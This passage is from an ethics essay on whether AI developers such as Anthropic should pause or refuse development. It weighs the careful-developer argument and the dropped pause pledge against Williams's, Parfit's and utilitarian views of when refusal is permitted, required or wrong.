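Anthropic justifies continuing to develop AI with the careful-developer argument. If it stopped while companies with weaker safeguards continued, those companies would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced systems. This could leave the world less safe. Amodei's claim that others will go ahead regardless supports this argument.

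The new condition follows naturally from the fifth premise. If all that matters is the difference a pause makes, a company without a lead has little reason to promise one, because its pause would hardly delay the technology.

Critics saw the change as the end of voluntary pauses. Developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is also when a company is least likely to have a significant lead. The company also has to judge its own lead, and it has a strong commercial interest in the answer. A firm pledge may be valuable even if keeping it wouldn't slow the technology much, because competitors can copy it and governments can turn it into law. A company that drops a pledge when it becomes expensive to keep also makes later pledges harder to believe.

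Parfit's test adds another criticism. Suppose two companies are level and each will pause only if it is ahead. Neither pauses, though both might have been willing to stop together. They could avoid this if each promised to pause when the other does, provided each could check that the other had paused. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down is aimed at the same problem.

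Anthropic's defenders can reply that its old pledge would not have restrained anyone else. This reply works if its competitors are much less careful and Anthropic has real influence over them. But if Zvi is right that the company's own practices fall far short, Anthropic is adding to the danger and setting a poor example.

### Permitted, required or wrong

Someone who rejects the fifth premise may still disagree with others about whether refusal is permitted, required or wrong.

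Williams's argument mainly supports the view that refusal is *permitted*. Nobody should demand that George abandon his deepest commitments because his rival has worse aims. But the argument depends on those commitments, so it gives his rival, who has none, no reason to refuse. It is also hard to apply to a company, whose staff may not share any deep commitment. An engineer can resign on George's grounds whatever the company decides.

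An argument that refusal is *required* must also apply to people who have no scruples about developing the technology. A utilitarian will say that the laboratory must refuse if a ten-year delay reduces the chance of catastrophe enough to outweigh what is lost by waiting. Even where one refusal makes no difference, several laboratories that go ahead together can be acting wrongly by Parfit's test, or by a rule against putting everyone else in mortal danger without their agreement.

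On the utilitarian view, refusal is *wrong* whenever going ahead would have even slightly better consequences. Most people would want a much larger difference before telling George that he had a duty to work on weapons. They might accept such a duty in a case like Jim's, where nineteen more people die if he refuses and the captives themselves are begging him to accept. The careful laboratory's case is rarely so clear. It would have to be confident that its replacement was much more dangerous and that building the technology itself would stop the replacement from building it. Unlike Jim's captives, the people it would put at risk have not asked it to go ahead.
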